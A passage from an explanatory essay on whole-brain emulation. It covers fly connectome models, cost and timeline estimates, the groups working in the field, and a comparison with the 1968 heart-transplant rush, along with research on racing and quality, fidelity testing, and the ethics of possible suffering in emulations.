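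A newer map could make one of the shortcuts unnecessary. The Janelia research campus in Virginia, with help from Google, mapped the more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. Zanichelli and colleagues listed the map among released connectomes in 2025, and it became widely known in 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that programmers were using it to play video games. About 33,000 of the neurons are in the nerve cord, which does roughly the job of a human spinal cord. A model that included them could in principle control the legs itself.

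People had checked the traced neurons for errors, but that shows only that the wiring is right. Mineault explains that the map still lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. He also found that most of the public demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, in which the fly appeared to play a rhythm game, said the fly could play only the one song it had learned.

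### No validated model of any brain

The American nonprofit Carboncopies Foundation wrote in its December 2025 newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect*, that there was "no validated working model of any brain", even for animals with a few hundred neurons. Its staff also praised Shiu's results, which is consistent because Shiu's team had validated parts of the fly's behaviour but not the working of its whole brain.

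Nothing published in 2026 has clearly overturned that statement. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argued that a modeller must show that an emulation's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living animal's. Completing a task is not enough, because a well-designed body can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step.

The foundation also disagrees with Zanichelli and colleagues about what is holding the field back. They blame a shortage of data, whereas the foundation thinks data are now plentiful and building and checking models is the harder problem. It is designing artificial brains whose workings are fully known, so that researchers can test whether their methods recover those workings. These tests should expose bad methods, but showing that a model matches a real brain requires recordings from that brain, so the shortage of data is also a large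 part of why models are hard to check.

### What a human emulation would cost

The largest piece of human brain scanned finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of them. Uncompressed images of an entire human brain at similar detail would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

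*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the same research, sets a budget threshold of $100 billion for a complete human connectome, or about $1.16 for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Mapping currently costs about $100 per neuron in small animals. Schons estimates that checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, whose neurons are larger and more branched.

Better software could close much of that gap. Google's PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons, reduces human checking about 80-fold. If it did so for all rodent neurons, checking would cost about $12.50 per neuron, still roughly ten times the whole allowance for a human neuron. The summary projects a total cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map within the $100 billion budget. But costs have fallen fastest in small animals, and a human neuron is much harder to trace than a fly's.

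Schons's own rough estimate for the first human map is also about $100 billion, and he expects later ones to cost tens of billions. Yet he expects the first human emulation, which would need such a map and much more, to cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. The $100 billion estimate assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the two figures are consistent only if mapping becomes much cheaper by then.

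Running the finished emulation would be a smaller obstacle. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest artificial neurons would need about 20,000 of the processors used for AI, as many as a large data centre holds. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 such processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The team had guessed the wiring from a scan of one member's brain that was far too coarse to show neurons, so the simulation was a test of computing power and not an emulation of him.

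The high cost of scanning would limit who could make the first human emulation, but not necessarily who could run it. Hobbyists who could never have mapped the male fly's connectome were soon experimenting with it because it was public. If a human emulation leaked or its makers published it, any organisation with a large data centre could try to run it.

### Who is working on it

The field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Most of the main groups are building tools or studying small animals, and only the first two in this table say they aim to emulate human brains:

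| Group | Stated aim | Work so far |
|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Emulate a mouse brain and later a human one | Connected a fly brain model to a simulated body |
| Carboncopies Foundation | Reproduce an individual's thinking and behaviour | Designing tests for emulation methods |
| E11 Bio, a research nonprofit | Make whole mouse connectomes feasible | Developed protein labels that give neurons different colours |
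| US National Institutes of Health | Scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and be equipped to map all of it by 2033 | Launched the programme in 2023 |
| Harvard, Janelia and Google Research | Record and map the brain of the same young zebrafish | Recorded about 70,000 neurons and scanned the brain |
| Deng, in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT | Build a digital brain from data on small animals | Developing methods to combine wiring, chemistry and activity |

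Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI* describes Eon's plans for mouse and human brains. Eon is also the most openly impatient of these groups, and Preserving Hope quotes its mission as "solving brain emulation as an engineering sprint, not a decades-long research program". The Carboncopies Foundation has nearly 100 team members and is writing an ethics framework alongside its technical work. It also mentions two new ventures, Sebastian Seung's Memazing and Timothy Busbice's ConnectomicAGI, but says only that they are working on related problems.

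None of these groups could pay for a human connectome at current prices. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that governments, philanthropists and companies would have to work together, as countries did to build the CERN physics laboratory. A private company might still be first if prices fell far enough or a very rich backer funded it.

Stanford University's Digital Brain Project sounds similar but has a different goal. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project plans to collect data for five years and train a model on them, and notes doubts about whether the model is feasible or would be useful. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) explains that volunteers will watch scenes, remember things and describe what they saw. Researchers will record their brain activity with a powerful MRI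 scanner and sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields.

Neither method can distinguish individual neurons. The model should predict activity across regions of the human brain, much as a language model predicts text, and it might help doctors choose treatments. But it will not copy the wiring of any participant's brain. The phrase "digital twin" adds to the confusion because IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses it to mean a copy of a single brain that can still learn.

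Even the first true emulation of a human brain might not be of a particular person. Schons expects modellers to combine data from many individuals, because no single brain could supply enough. The result would be a generic human brain without anyone's memories or personality. If he is right, the first team to succeed might not have one source person to ask for consent.

### How long it might take

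In 2026 Schons predicted an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain within three to eight years. If that succeeded, he thought a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s. He said the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the 2090s.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the same estimate of three to eight years for flies and zebrafish and put human emulation "a few decades away". This is not independent support, because the institute's article reported on the research Schons led, and one of his co-authors was an Allen Institute scientist.

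Other neuroscientists are less optimistic about the early steps. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate that mapping a mouse brain alone will take another 10 to 15 years, whereas Schons thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. According to Preserving Hope, much of the fly research community thought before Eon's announcement that uploading a fly was probably decades away. If these more cautious researchers are right, Schons's date for a human emulation is much too early, because it depends on success with small animals first.

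*The fly in the digital machine* (2026), an anonymous article, says Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, though Eon's own account of its fly gives no date. By comparison, the National Institutes of Health programme expects to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The article also mentions the Human Brain Project, a European programme that began in 2013 with hopes of simulating a human brain within a decade and closed in 2023 without doing so.

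AI could make all these forecasts too cautious. It has already removed much of the work of tracing neurons. Schons doubts it will speed up the whole process as much, because people still have to prepare tissue and record from living animals, and chemistry limits how fast they can go. This argument is good for laboratory work but weaker for inferring how neurons behave from their structure. That inference is a problem of finding patterns in data, and progress on it would reduce the need for recordings.

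### Compared with December 1967

Brain emulation today has much less prior work to build on than heart transplantation had when Barnard operated on Washkansky. By then, surgeons had done the entire operation in hundreds of dogs and had encouraging results from kidney transplants in people. No animal has yet gone through the whole process of emulation, from recording and scanning to a validated working copy. In that respect, the field is closer to where heart transplantation was in the late 1950s, before any dog had recovered with a transplanted heart.

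Surgeons could attach a heart long before they could control rejection. Similarly, researchers can now map a small brain much better than they can tell what its neurons are doing. But an ordinary open-heart unit could afford to attempt a transplant in 1967, while a human connectome is for now too expensive to allow an attempt at emulation at a similarly early stage.

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to validate emulations of worms, fish and flies before anyone funds the emulation of a mammal. The animal emulations could show later teams what might go wrong in a human one. The heart surgeons had a similar warning when Lower's dogs developed coronary disease.

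## Would a first human emulation set off a similar rush?

Nearly all the heart transplants of the rush came after the race to be first was over. A rush of emulations might also start in earnest only after someone had made the first one. Researchers know a fair amount about how people behave while racing to be first, but much less about what everyone else does after the race ends.

### What racing does to careful work

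The best evidence comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins. Researchers shine X-rays through a crystal of a protein and fit a model of its atoms to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 deposits, each the first structure in the archive for its protein.

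The archive suits the question because its scores measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the topic. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into one index: how fine the detail in the X-ray data was, how well the model predicted data that the scientist had set aside, and how many of the angles in the protein's backbone were implausible. They also estimated how important each protein had looked beforehand by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using facts available at the start, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

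They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of that ranking with proteins at the 10th. Scientists had raced for priority on about 6% of the less important proteins, and the rate was nearly four percentage points higher for the important ones. A structure typically took 1.8 years to finish. Scientists finished the important structures about two and a half months sooner than the less important ones, but their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

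Important proteins might simply be harder to work with. Adjusting for the size of the molecule made little difference, so Hill and Stein looked at scientists who had less reason to hurry, those in publicly funded structural-genomics consortia. The consortia try to cover as wide a variety of proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Their work was about as good as other scientists' on unimportant proteins and clearly better on important ones. Even in the consortia, quality fell somewhat with importance. Subtracting that decline from the decline among other scientists leaves 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They think this is probably an underestimate, since the consortia may compete a little too.

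They also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some of them, chosen at random, that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and told the rest that nobody was. Those with a rival said they expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and they scored only 3.4% lower on a simple index of planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

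Teams may rush to beat a rival that doesn't exist. Biologists who imagined a result good enough for a top journal guessed there was a 72% chance that another team was working on the same project. In the archive, teams raced over only a little more than 10% of even the most important proteins. Part of this gap exists because the archive shows only races in which both teams nearly finished. Still, a group working on emulation in private could hurry to beat competitors who were years behind or had given up.

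A team's incentive to rush also depends on how much it would lose by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams that lost races to publish first received 21% fewer citations, and their 2023 draft described these races as "not winner-take-all". The first team to run a human emulation would probably get a larger share of the credit, as Barnard did for the first heart transplant, so teams would have more reason to hurry.

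In structural biology, other scientists eventually closed about three quarters of the gap in quality by depositing better structures of the same proteins. This usually required starting again with a new crystal, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The poor structures hurt nobody, but if an early emulation suffered, making a better one later would not undo that.

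### A model of a dangerous race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how a race to develop artificial intelligence might affect safety. According to the paper, the model also fits other technologies in which arriving first brings a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

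A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is:

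1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

More teams make this worse. A team that cuts its precautions makes its own victory more dangerous, but the added danger affects it only if it wins. In a crowded field it probably won't win, so it has less to lose by cutting them.

Knowledge of rivals can also do harm. Suppose enmity is 1, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety at least 0.3 below the leader's. Losing is worth nothing to it, so it will do this whenever that leaves it any chance of success. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could overtake only by accepting certain disaster. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If neither team knew how narrow the lead was, neither could respond this way.

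With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

However, extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. In the table, halving the enmity among five teams makes the race safer than keeping their capabilities secret does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries.

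The percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows what μ or e would be for brain emulation. A team could cut corners and save years by skipping the validated animal emulations that Zanichelli and colleagues want first. That would correspond to a low μ, which is at the dangerous end of the model's range.

In the model, a disaster is also equally bad for everyone, including the winner. A failed emulation might hurt mainly the emulated person, while the team kept its fame, as Barnard did after Washkansky died. In that respect, the model probably understates the temptation to rush.

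Neither the model nor the protein data can explain a rush like that of 1968. The model ends when somebody wins. Hill and Stein counted later attempts to improve a structure, but they did not study whether a famous success draws in dozens of newcomers. The only guide here to whether a first emulation would do so is how closely the conditions of 1968 would recur.

### Comparing the conditions

| Condition | Heart transplants in 1968 | A human emulation |
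|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Low for a hospital that already did open-heart surgery | Enormous for a new scan, far lower for running an existing one |
| Groups able to try | More than 20 centres ready in December 1967 | None today, and perhaps one or two at first |
| Copying the method | In print within a month and easy to learn | Hard to repeat, but the product is a file |
| Visible first success | A beating heart, then a patient who went home | A conversation, which other software could imitate |
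| Prestige | Firsts for countries and hospitals as well as the world | Probably much the same |
| Willing subjects | Many dying patients, few donors | One source person could supply every run |
| Outside review | Committees that judged one patient at a time | No settled arrangement |

Cost makes the largest difference to the race. If a human connectome still costs anything like today's estimate of $100 billion, there may be a single international consortium with no competitors. National rivalry could produce a second, but is very unlikely to produce forty.

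Some people in the field expect it to be much cheaper. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, told a meeting near Oxford that a team could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million, a thousandth of the other figure. He also discussed uploading a person within five years. Nothing since then has come close to confirming this. But if he is right about the price, many universities and rich individuals could afford an attempt, and the field would look much more like heart surgery in 1968.

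A group could also cut the cost by lowering the standard for an emulation. One team at the workshop proposed a "lo-fi" upload of a mouse for about $10 million. They would record video and sound throughout the mouse's life, train an artificial neural network to behave as the mouse did, and check the result against a scan of the mouse's brain wiring. Someone could try the same with a person who had left enough recordings, and call the result an emulation. Heart surgeons couldn't lower the standard this way, because the patient's circulation had to depend on the new heart.

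This weakens the comparison with Barnard's success, which nobody could doubt. Even a true emulation might talk much like a language model trained on the person's letters, so sceptical scientists might hold back from trying to repeat the work. But if the first claim were disputed, several groups could keep racing to be first even after one had announced success.

Outside review might be even weaker than it was in 1968. An ethics committee could examine the source person's consent before death, much as hospital committees examined each candidate for a heart. But researchers might not need anyone's permission to start the finished program again. People at the workshop wanted standards for recognising sentience in emulations but thought there was no good precedent for doing so.

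### One scan, many runs

A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses. If a model needed ten bytes to describe each one, the finished emulation would take up about a petabyte, or a thousand one-terabyte drives. The raw images from the scan would fill two billion of those drives. A team that had spent years and a fortune on the scan could therefore copy the finished emulation onto a few racks of equipment.

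Follow-on attempts might then come mostly from one place. The 1968 rush was partly like this, since most of its heart transplants were also repeats, many of them by a few busy surgeons. A rush of emulations could resemble Cooley's programme in Houston, without the dozens of hospitals that, like the one in São Paulo, tried once or twice and gave up.

There could be far more runs than there were transplants, however. A single real-time emulation might fill a large data centre, so a team could not run many at once, but it could restart the same one repeatedly. One data centre could fit 8,760 hour-long runs into a year, while surgeons took four years to do 184 heart transplants. It is debatable whether each restart would be a new subject or the same one waking up again, but if the model had a painful flaw, every run would have it.

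This could happen even if nobody were ambitious or hungry for publicity. A surgeon had to find a patient, a donor and a reason to believe the next operation would go better, whereas engineers fix software by changing something and running it again. If the first version of an emulation worked badly, restarting it would be the obvious next step, and most of the people involved might not think of it as another attempt on a human subject.

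Researchers would also learn less from a hundred runs of one emulation than from a hundred patients. Each heart recipient had a different body and a different donor, so surgeons could gradually learn which combinations did well. Copies of one file would all share the same scan and the same mistakes, so researchers could learn how to repair that emulation, but not whether the method would work on someone else's brain.

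Other groups could join in if the file spread. Foresight Institute lists security failures and the mistreatment of conscious emulations among the workshop's main worries. The owners might also license the file. The economist Robin Hanson told the workshop that if emulations became cheap, most would be copies of the most productive people, working long hours for subsistence wages. But the owners could equally well keep the file to themselves. Any surgeon could learn Barnard's method from a journal, whereas a team that guarded its file could prevent most follow-on attempts by outsiders as long as scanning stayed expensive.

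### Would the prize be worth it?

The future Hanson describes depends on emulations being cheap compared with other ways of doing the same work. Jacob Cannell, another speaker at the workshop, argued that emulations would be economically viable only if they cost no more than artificial intelligence of comparable ability.

That looks very hard to achieve. If an emulation needed 20,000 processors and each rented for $2 an hour, an hour of emulated thought would cost $40,000. A professional who charges $200 an hour would be 200 times cheaper, and an AI system designed for the task would probably be cheaper still. Better hardware would lower the price of other AI as well as that of emulations. Much of a brain's activity also goes to things an employer has no use for, such as controlling a body. Most forecasts put human emulation decades away, so purpose-built AI will very likely be doing most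 of the suitable work before the first emulation runs.

This is a good argument against a rush of companies copying emulated workers, but a weaker one against the first attempts, because people also want emulation for reasons other than cheap labour. Money also explains little of the 1968 rush.

The other main motive Cannell named was the continuation of a person's identity, or immortality. AI systems that do better work than an emulation would not weaken this motive. Someone who hopes to survive death might, like Washkansky, accept terrible odds because the alternative is certain death. At $40,000 an hour, running one emulation continuously would cost about $350 million a year, so at first only the very rich could buy this. A handful of dying billionaires could pay for several attempts, and each of them would need a new scan of their own brain.

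Wanting to finish before dangerous AI arrives is a stranger motive, but it was the main reason for the 2023 workshop. The organisers thought that software based directly on human brains might share human values, and they wanted to know whether extra effort could make it available in time. If Schons's dates are right, it almost certainly could not. The organisers also acknowledged a concern that the research might speed up AI without making it safer. A group that believed it was racing to avert a catastrophe would still see every year of animal testing as a risk in itself, and an agreement with other emulation teams would not remove its reason to hurry.

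So the argument from AI gives more reason to expect fewer customers than to expect less temptation to be first. It also doesn't rule out the repeated runs a team would make while trying to get its emulation to work.

### What happened after the fly

Eon Systems' fly demonstration of March 2026 is a small test of how quickly a publicised emulation draws followers. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* repeats the first announcement's claim that the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviour. Within days, Eon said its team had been "pleasantly surprised" by the attention and warned readers not to take the fly as proof that wiring alone can produce an animal's full range of behaviour.

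Other groups were already close. In January, *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, listed the published fly brain and fly bodies that anyone could combine. In February, a month before Eon's video, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) described a controller for a simulated fly body with the connectome built into the controller. In June, *Nature* published a map of how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

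By late November, several projects had simulated flies. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) cites one that reported a simulated fly finding its way to a smell, another that ran both a male and a female nervous system in walking bodies, and a third that catalogued which behaviours emerged. Muñoz Arias, the paper's only author, added his own project, which connected both nervous systems to bodies that could walk and fly. When the maps and software are public, one engineer can do in months what would have been impossible a few years earlier.

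The followers did more than repeat the stunt. Muñoz Arias compared the real wiring with scrambled versions, ranging from a shuffle of the whole nervous system to one that only exchanged connections among neurons of the same type. With the real wiring, sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis. This response disappeared under the coarser shuffles but remained when neurons of the same type exchanged connections, so it depends on which types of neuron connect to each other, not on which individual neurons do. He also found that the wiring could make a leg resist a push but could not hold the body upright or coordinate six legs, so he had to add controllers for walking and stable flight, and he labelled each one.

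He also rebuilt the smell-following fly. Its makers had reported that rewired networks could not do the task, which seemed to show that the real wiring mattered. In the rebuilt version, a hand-written rule steered the fly, and the network supplied a single number for how attractive the smell was. In his own tests, with only five scrambled networks in a comparison, the real one would fall outside their range by chance a third of the time, so he looked for results that held up across several comparisons.

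The checks therefore improved as more people joined in, which did not happen in the autumn of 1968. Part of the reason is that scientists earn credit for finding faults in other people's fly models, and they can do so without waiting for patients to die. Eon may not have caused much of this activity. The new maps would have attracted researchers anyway, just as some hospitals were considering heart transplants before Barnard operated. Some of the work had little to do with uploading. *FlyCNS* (2026), for instance, drew on the connectome to organise information in control systems with limited communication.

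The expensive part, mapping the whole nervous system, happened very few times, though. The later projects Muñoz Arias describes drew on the same two maps, much as follow-on attempts with a human emulation might all use one scan. Researchers could also test the wiring by scrambling it as often as they liked. The same test on a human emulation would mean deliberately running damaged copies of a person's brain.

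## How would anyone know that an emulation had gone wrong?

The surgeons of 1968 could not overlook their failures for long, because the patients died. The deaths were public and dated, so anyone could count them. An emulation can fail without dying, and its operator can pause it, return it to an earlier state or delete it. People outside the building may never learn that it ran.

### From a crash to a confused mind

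An emulation might not run at all. The program could stop, or the simulated neurons could all fall silent or all fire at once. Engineers would see this immediately, though not whether the network had experienced anything before it failed. Outsiders might hear of it too, because someone would have given up their brain for the attempt. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an article about Anders Sandberg's work on emulation, compares the destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

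An emulation might also run without behaving coherently. Observers could record garbled speech, aimless movements of the simulated body and abnormal neural firing. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes one possible cause. A simulation advances in short time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons start firing in sync when they shouldn't. Halving the step length typically doubles the computing needed, so a team short of money might accept some of the error.

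The cause of a problem would often be hard to identify. Garbled speech could come from a bad scan, wrong settings for the neurons or a faulty link to the simulated body, much as the shadows on Washkansky's lungs could have meant rejection or infection.

It would be harder still to know what such an emulation was going through. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first Emma hardly has beliefs or desires. After much trial and error, it reaches a stage that would look like progress to the engineers, but its processing resembles dreaming or psychosis, probably with real sensations and emotions in a broken stream.

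### Missing memories

An emulation that talked sensibly could still lack some of the source person's memories or traits. Neuroscientists think the brain stores memories in the connections between neurons, so if the tracing software missed connections, memories could be lost or distorted. Linssen and Koene compare the result to amnesia. Getting 1% of a human brain's synapses wrong would mean roughly a trillion mistakes. Nobody knows how much a person would lose, because that depends on where the mistakes fall and how well the brain tolerates them.

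Observers could test only what they knew to ask about. Relatives could check a childhood address or the events of a wedding, but not a memory that the source person had never shared. The emulation might not notice that such a memory was missing either.

### Distress that nobody sees

A distressed emulation might be unable to say so. The scan could have damaged the regions that produce speech, or engineers might not have connected those regions to any output. Brain organoids, small lab-grown clusters of human neurons, already raise this problem. Discover Magazine's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* (2023) points out that people and animals show distress through their bodies, which organoids lack.

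An emulation would in one way be easier to examine than a patient, because its operator could read the activity of every simulated neuron, look for patterns that accompany pain in people, and stop the run if they appeared. But *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), the preprint of Bradley and Saad's paper, warns that an emulation in development could spend much of its time in states far outside the normal human range, where knowledge of human brains might not apply. A pain monitor would then be least reliable for the most damaged emulations. The preprint also notes that a developer has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is not the same as preventing suffering.

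Praise from an emulation would also be weak evidence that the emulation had worked, because the first people emulated will probably already be enthusiastic about uploading. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dying or dead for possible revival. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of such an enthusiast would, by definition, go on sounding enthusiastic.

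Even an accurate emulation might be distressed because it understood its situation. Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body could change someone's personality, needs and goals. They suggest testing an emulation right after the upload, before such changes become hard to tell apart from errors in the copy.

### Tests of fidelity

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish whether a model counts as an emulation from how faithful it is. A model can copy the brain's inner workings in enough detail to qualify and still make poor predictions. They also report that the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds them strong on connections between neurons but lacking in behavioural validation.

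Linssen and Koene propose testing an emulation at two levels. The first checks whether neurons in the simulated network fire as often and as regularly as those in a real one, whether groups of them fire as closely in step, and whether the network responds to a stimulus in the same way. The second compares the emulation with the source person on standard tests of memory, planning, language and movement, and on personal memories and professional skills. The aim is to match the original, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

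For a human emulation, most of the evidence would have to come from behaviour, because recordings from living human brains cover so little. The source person would also have to take every test used for comparison before dying. If the first emulation combined data from many people, as Schons expects, testers could compare it only with what is typical of humans.

An emulation could also do well on familiar material and fail on anything new. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) proposes testing a model of a person's behaviour in situations that researchers did not use to build it. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar case for models of brain activity, which might predict an undisturbed brain's activity well but not its response to an intervention. Such tests are much harder to pass by imitation. But a thorough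 check of how an emulation reacts to fear or pain would mean frightening or hurting it.

The Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene both work, avoids this by using artificial brains to test the methods before anyone applies them to a person. In its Brain Emulation Challenge, competitors see only the kind of data that researchers would collect from real tissue, and try to reconstruct the circuit that produced it. The organisers then compare the structure of each entry, and how it turns inputs into outputs, with the hidden original, and send back a report of the errors.

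Researchers can't score a reconstruction of real tissue against the right answer because they don't know it. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, neuroscience has no standard reference brain whose circuits anyone fully understands, and barely has one even for the worm. The foundation plans a challenge using a series of increasingly complex artificial brains, and was still preparing to launch it in December 2025. But an artificial brain contains only the mechanisms its designers thought to include, so a reconstruction method could score perfectly and still miss something that matters in a real brain.

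Another competition might one day make it possible to check an emulation for missing memories without running it. The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation support a $100,000 prize for the first team to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. Nobody has won it, and the organisers are still deciding what counts as "non-trivial".

### Sandberg's rule of caution

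None of these tests would show whether an emulation felt anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he recommends erring on the side of caution. He proposes a principle of analogy, under which the treatment of emulated animals is judged by comparison with the treatment of real ones. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, he argues, pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse. Researchers could give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system.

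The tail example is about the person doing the pinching, so it might hold even if the emulated mouse felt nothing. The advice about painkillers makes sense only if the mouse might feel pain. Following it would do little harm to many experiments, though an emulation without a pain system is a less faithful copy. The analogy with a real mouse works best for an accurate emulation. A badly flawed one could be in a state no living mouse has experienced, and then the real animal would be a poor guide.

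Sandberg also warned that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged human emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". He thought it might be wrong to switch them off, and was unsure whether it would be acceptable to store one while researchers tried to make a better version. In a talk covered in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he said an emulation might have rights but a life not worth living, or be unable to express its wishes. A team that followed his advice could not simply discard a flawed emulation, and might have to care for it indefinitely, as it would for a patient.

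Sandberg nevertheless thinks a human emulation could provide useful evidence, because people could ask it whether it was conscious or in pain. He told Live Science that reasoning alone would not settle the matter and that "we have to build these systems". But this test would require creating something that might suffer.

### Metzinger's argument for a ban

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Schons estimates that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, just before that ban would end.

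Metzinger argues from the principle that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day outnumber people, so the increase could be enormous and irreversible. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that covers both machines and animals. He considers it unethical to take such a large risk blindly. Further research could justify ending the ban early or extending it.

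He also sets out four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences the suffering as its own.
3. It can have experiences that it wants to end.
4. It experiences them as directly real and cannot distance itself from them.

Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. Someone designing a new kind of mind might be able to do this, for example by making a machine that experiences its model of itself as only a model. The makers of an emulation have far less freedom, because a faithful copy of a human brain would reproduce whatever makes people meet the conditions. If the copy were conscious, it would probably meet the other three as well.

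The conditions imply that an emulation too incoherent to have a model of itself could not suffer, so improving it might make suffering possible. Metzinger also thinks a conscious being may suffer when its model of itself is at risk of falling apart. A partly working emulation could therefore be worse off than one that doesn't work at all or one that works well.

Gizmodo quotes an earlier argument by Metzinger that applies here. He compared the first conscious machines to infants that scientists had engineered to have mental impairments. No ethics committee would approve creating such infants, he argued, but the machines would have nobody to speak for them. He also concedes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might create the first case of it.

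### If software feels nothing

Others think Metzinger is worrying about something that could not happen. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that his call for a ban, as he formulated it, rests on a category error, the mistake of treating one kind of thing as another.

If experience depends on living tissue, the reason may be that neurons constantly convert information between electrical and chemical forms. In that case, a computer that only calculated the results of those conversions would feel nothing.

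Metzinger doesn't have to win this dispute, because his argument relies only on the claim that nobody can yet rule out suffering. An opponent must therefore be nearly certain that software feels nothing, or show that waiting would sacrifice too much. That certainty is harder to justify for an emulation than for most programs, because an emulation copies the organ that produces suffering in people. Consciousness might also depend on details smaller than a neuron, in which case a crude emulation would feel nothing, but a more detailed one might suffer without behaving very differently.

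The two views lead to different judgements of the same events:

| Event | If emulations can feel | If software feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The emulation runs incoherently | Someone may be confused or terrified | The team has wasted computing time |
| An accurate emulation reports pain | The team must relieve it or stop | The program is working as intended |
| An accurate emulation seems content | Probably a success | A useful model, but nobody has survived |
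| The operator deletes it | Possibly a killing | The loss of a file |

The Carboncopies Foundation worries about the third event, in which the emulation is a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. This would be a complete failure for a source person who had hoped to survive, and no test of behaviour could reveal it.

### Who keeps the record

Sandberg points out that stopping an emulation is less final than a human death, because an operator could restore it from a backup and it would lose only what it had learned since the backup. This might make a mistake less serious, but it would also erase the best evidence of the mistake, the emulation's own memory. An emulation reset after an hour of agony would remember none of it, and the only evidence left would be in logs that the operator controlled.

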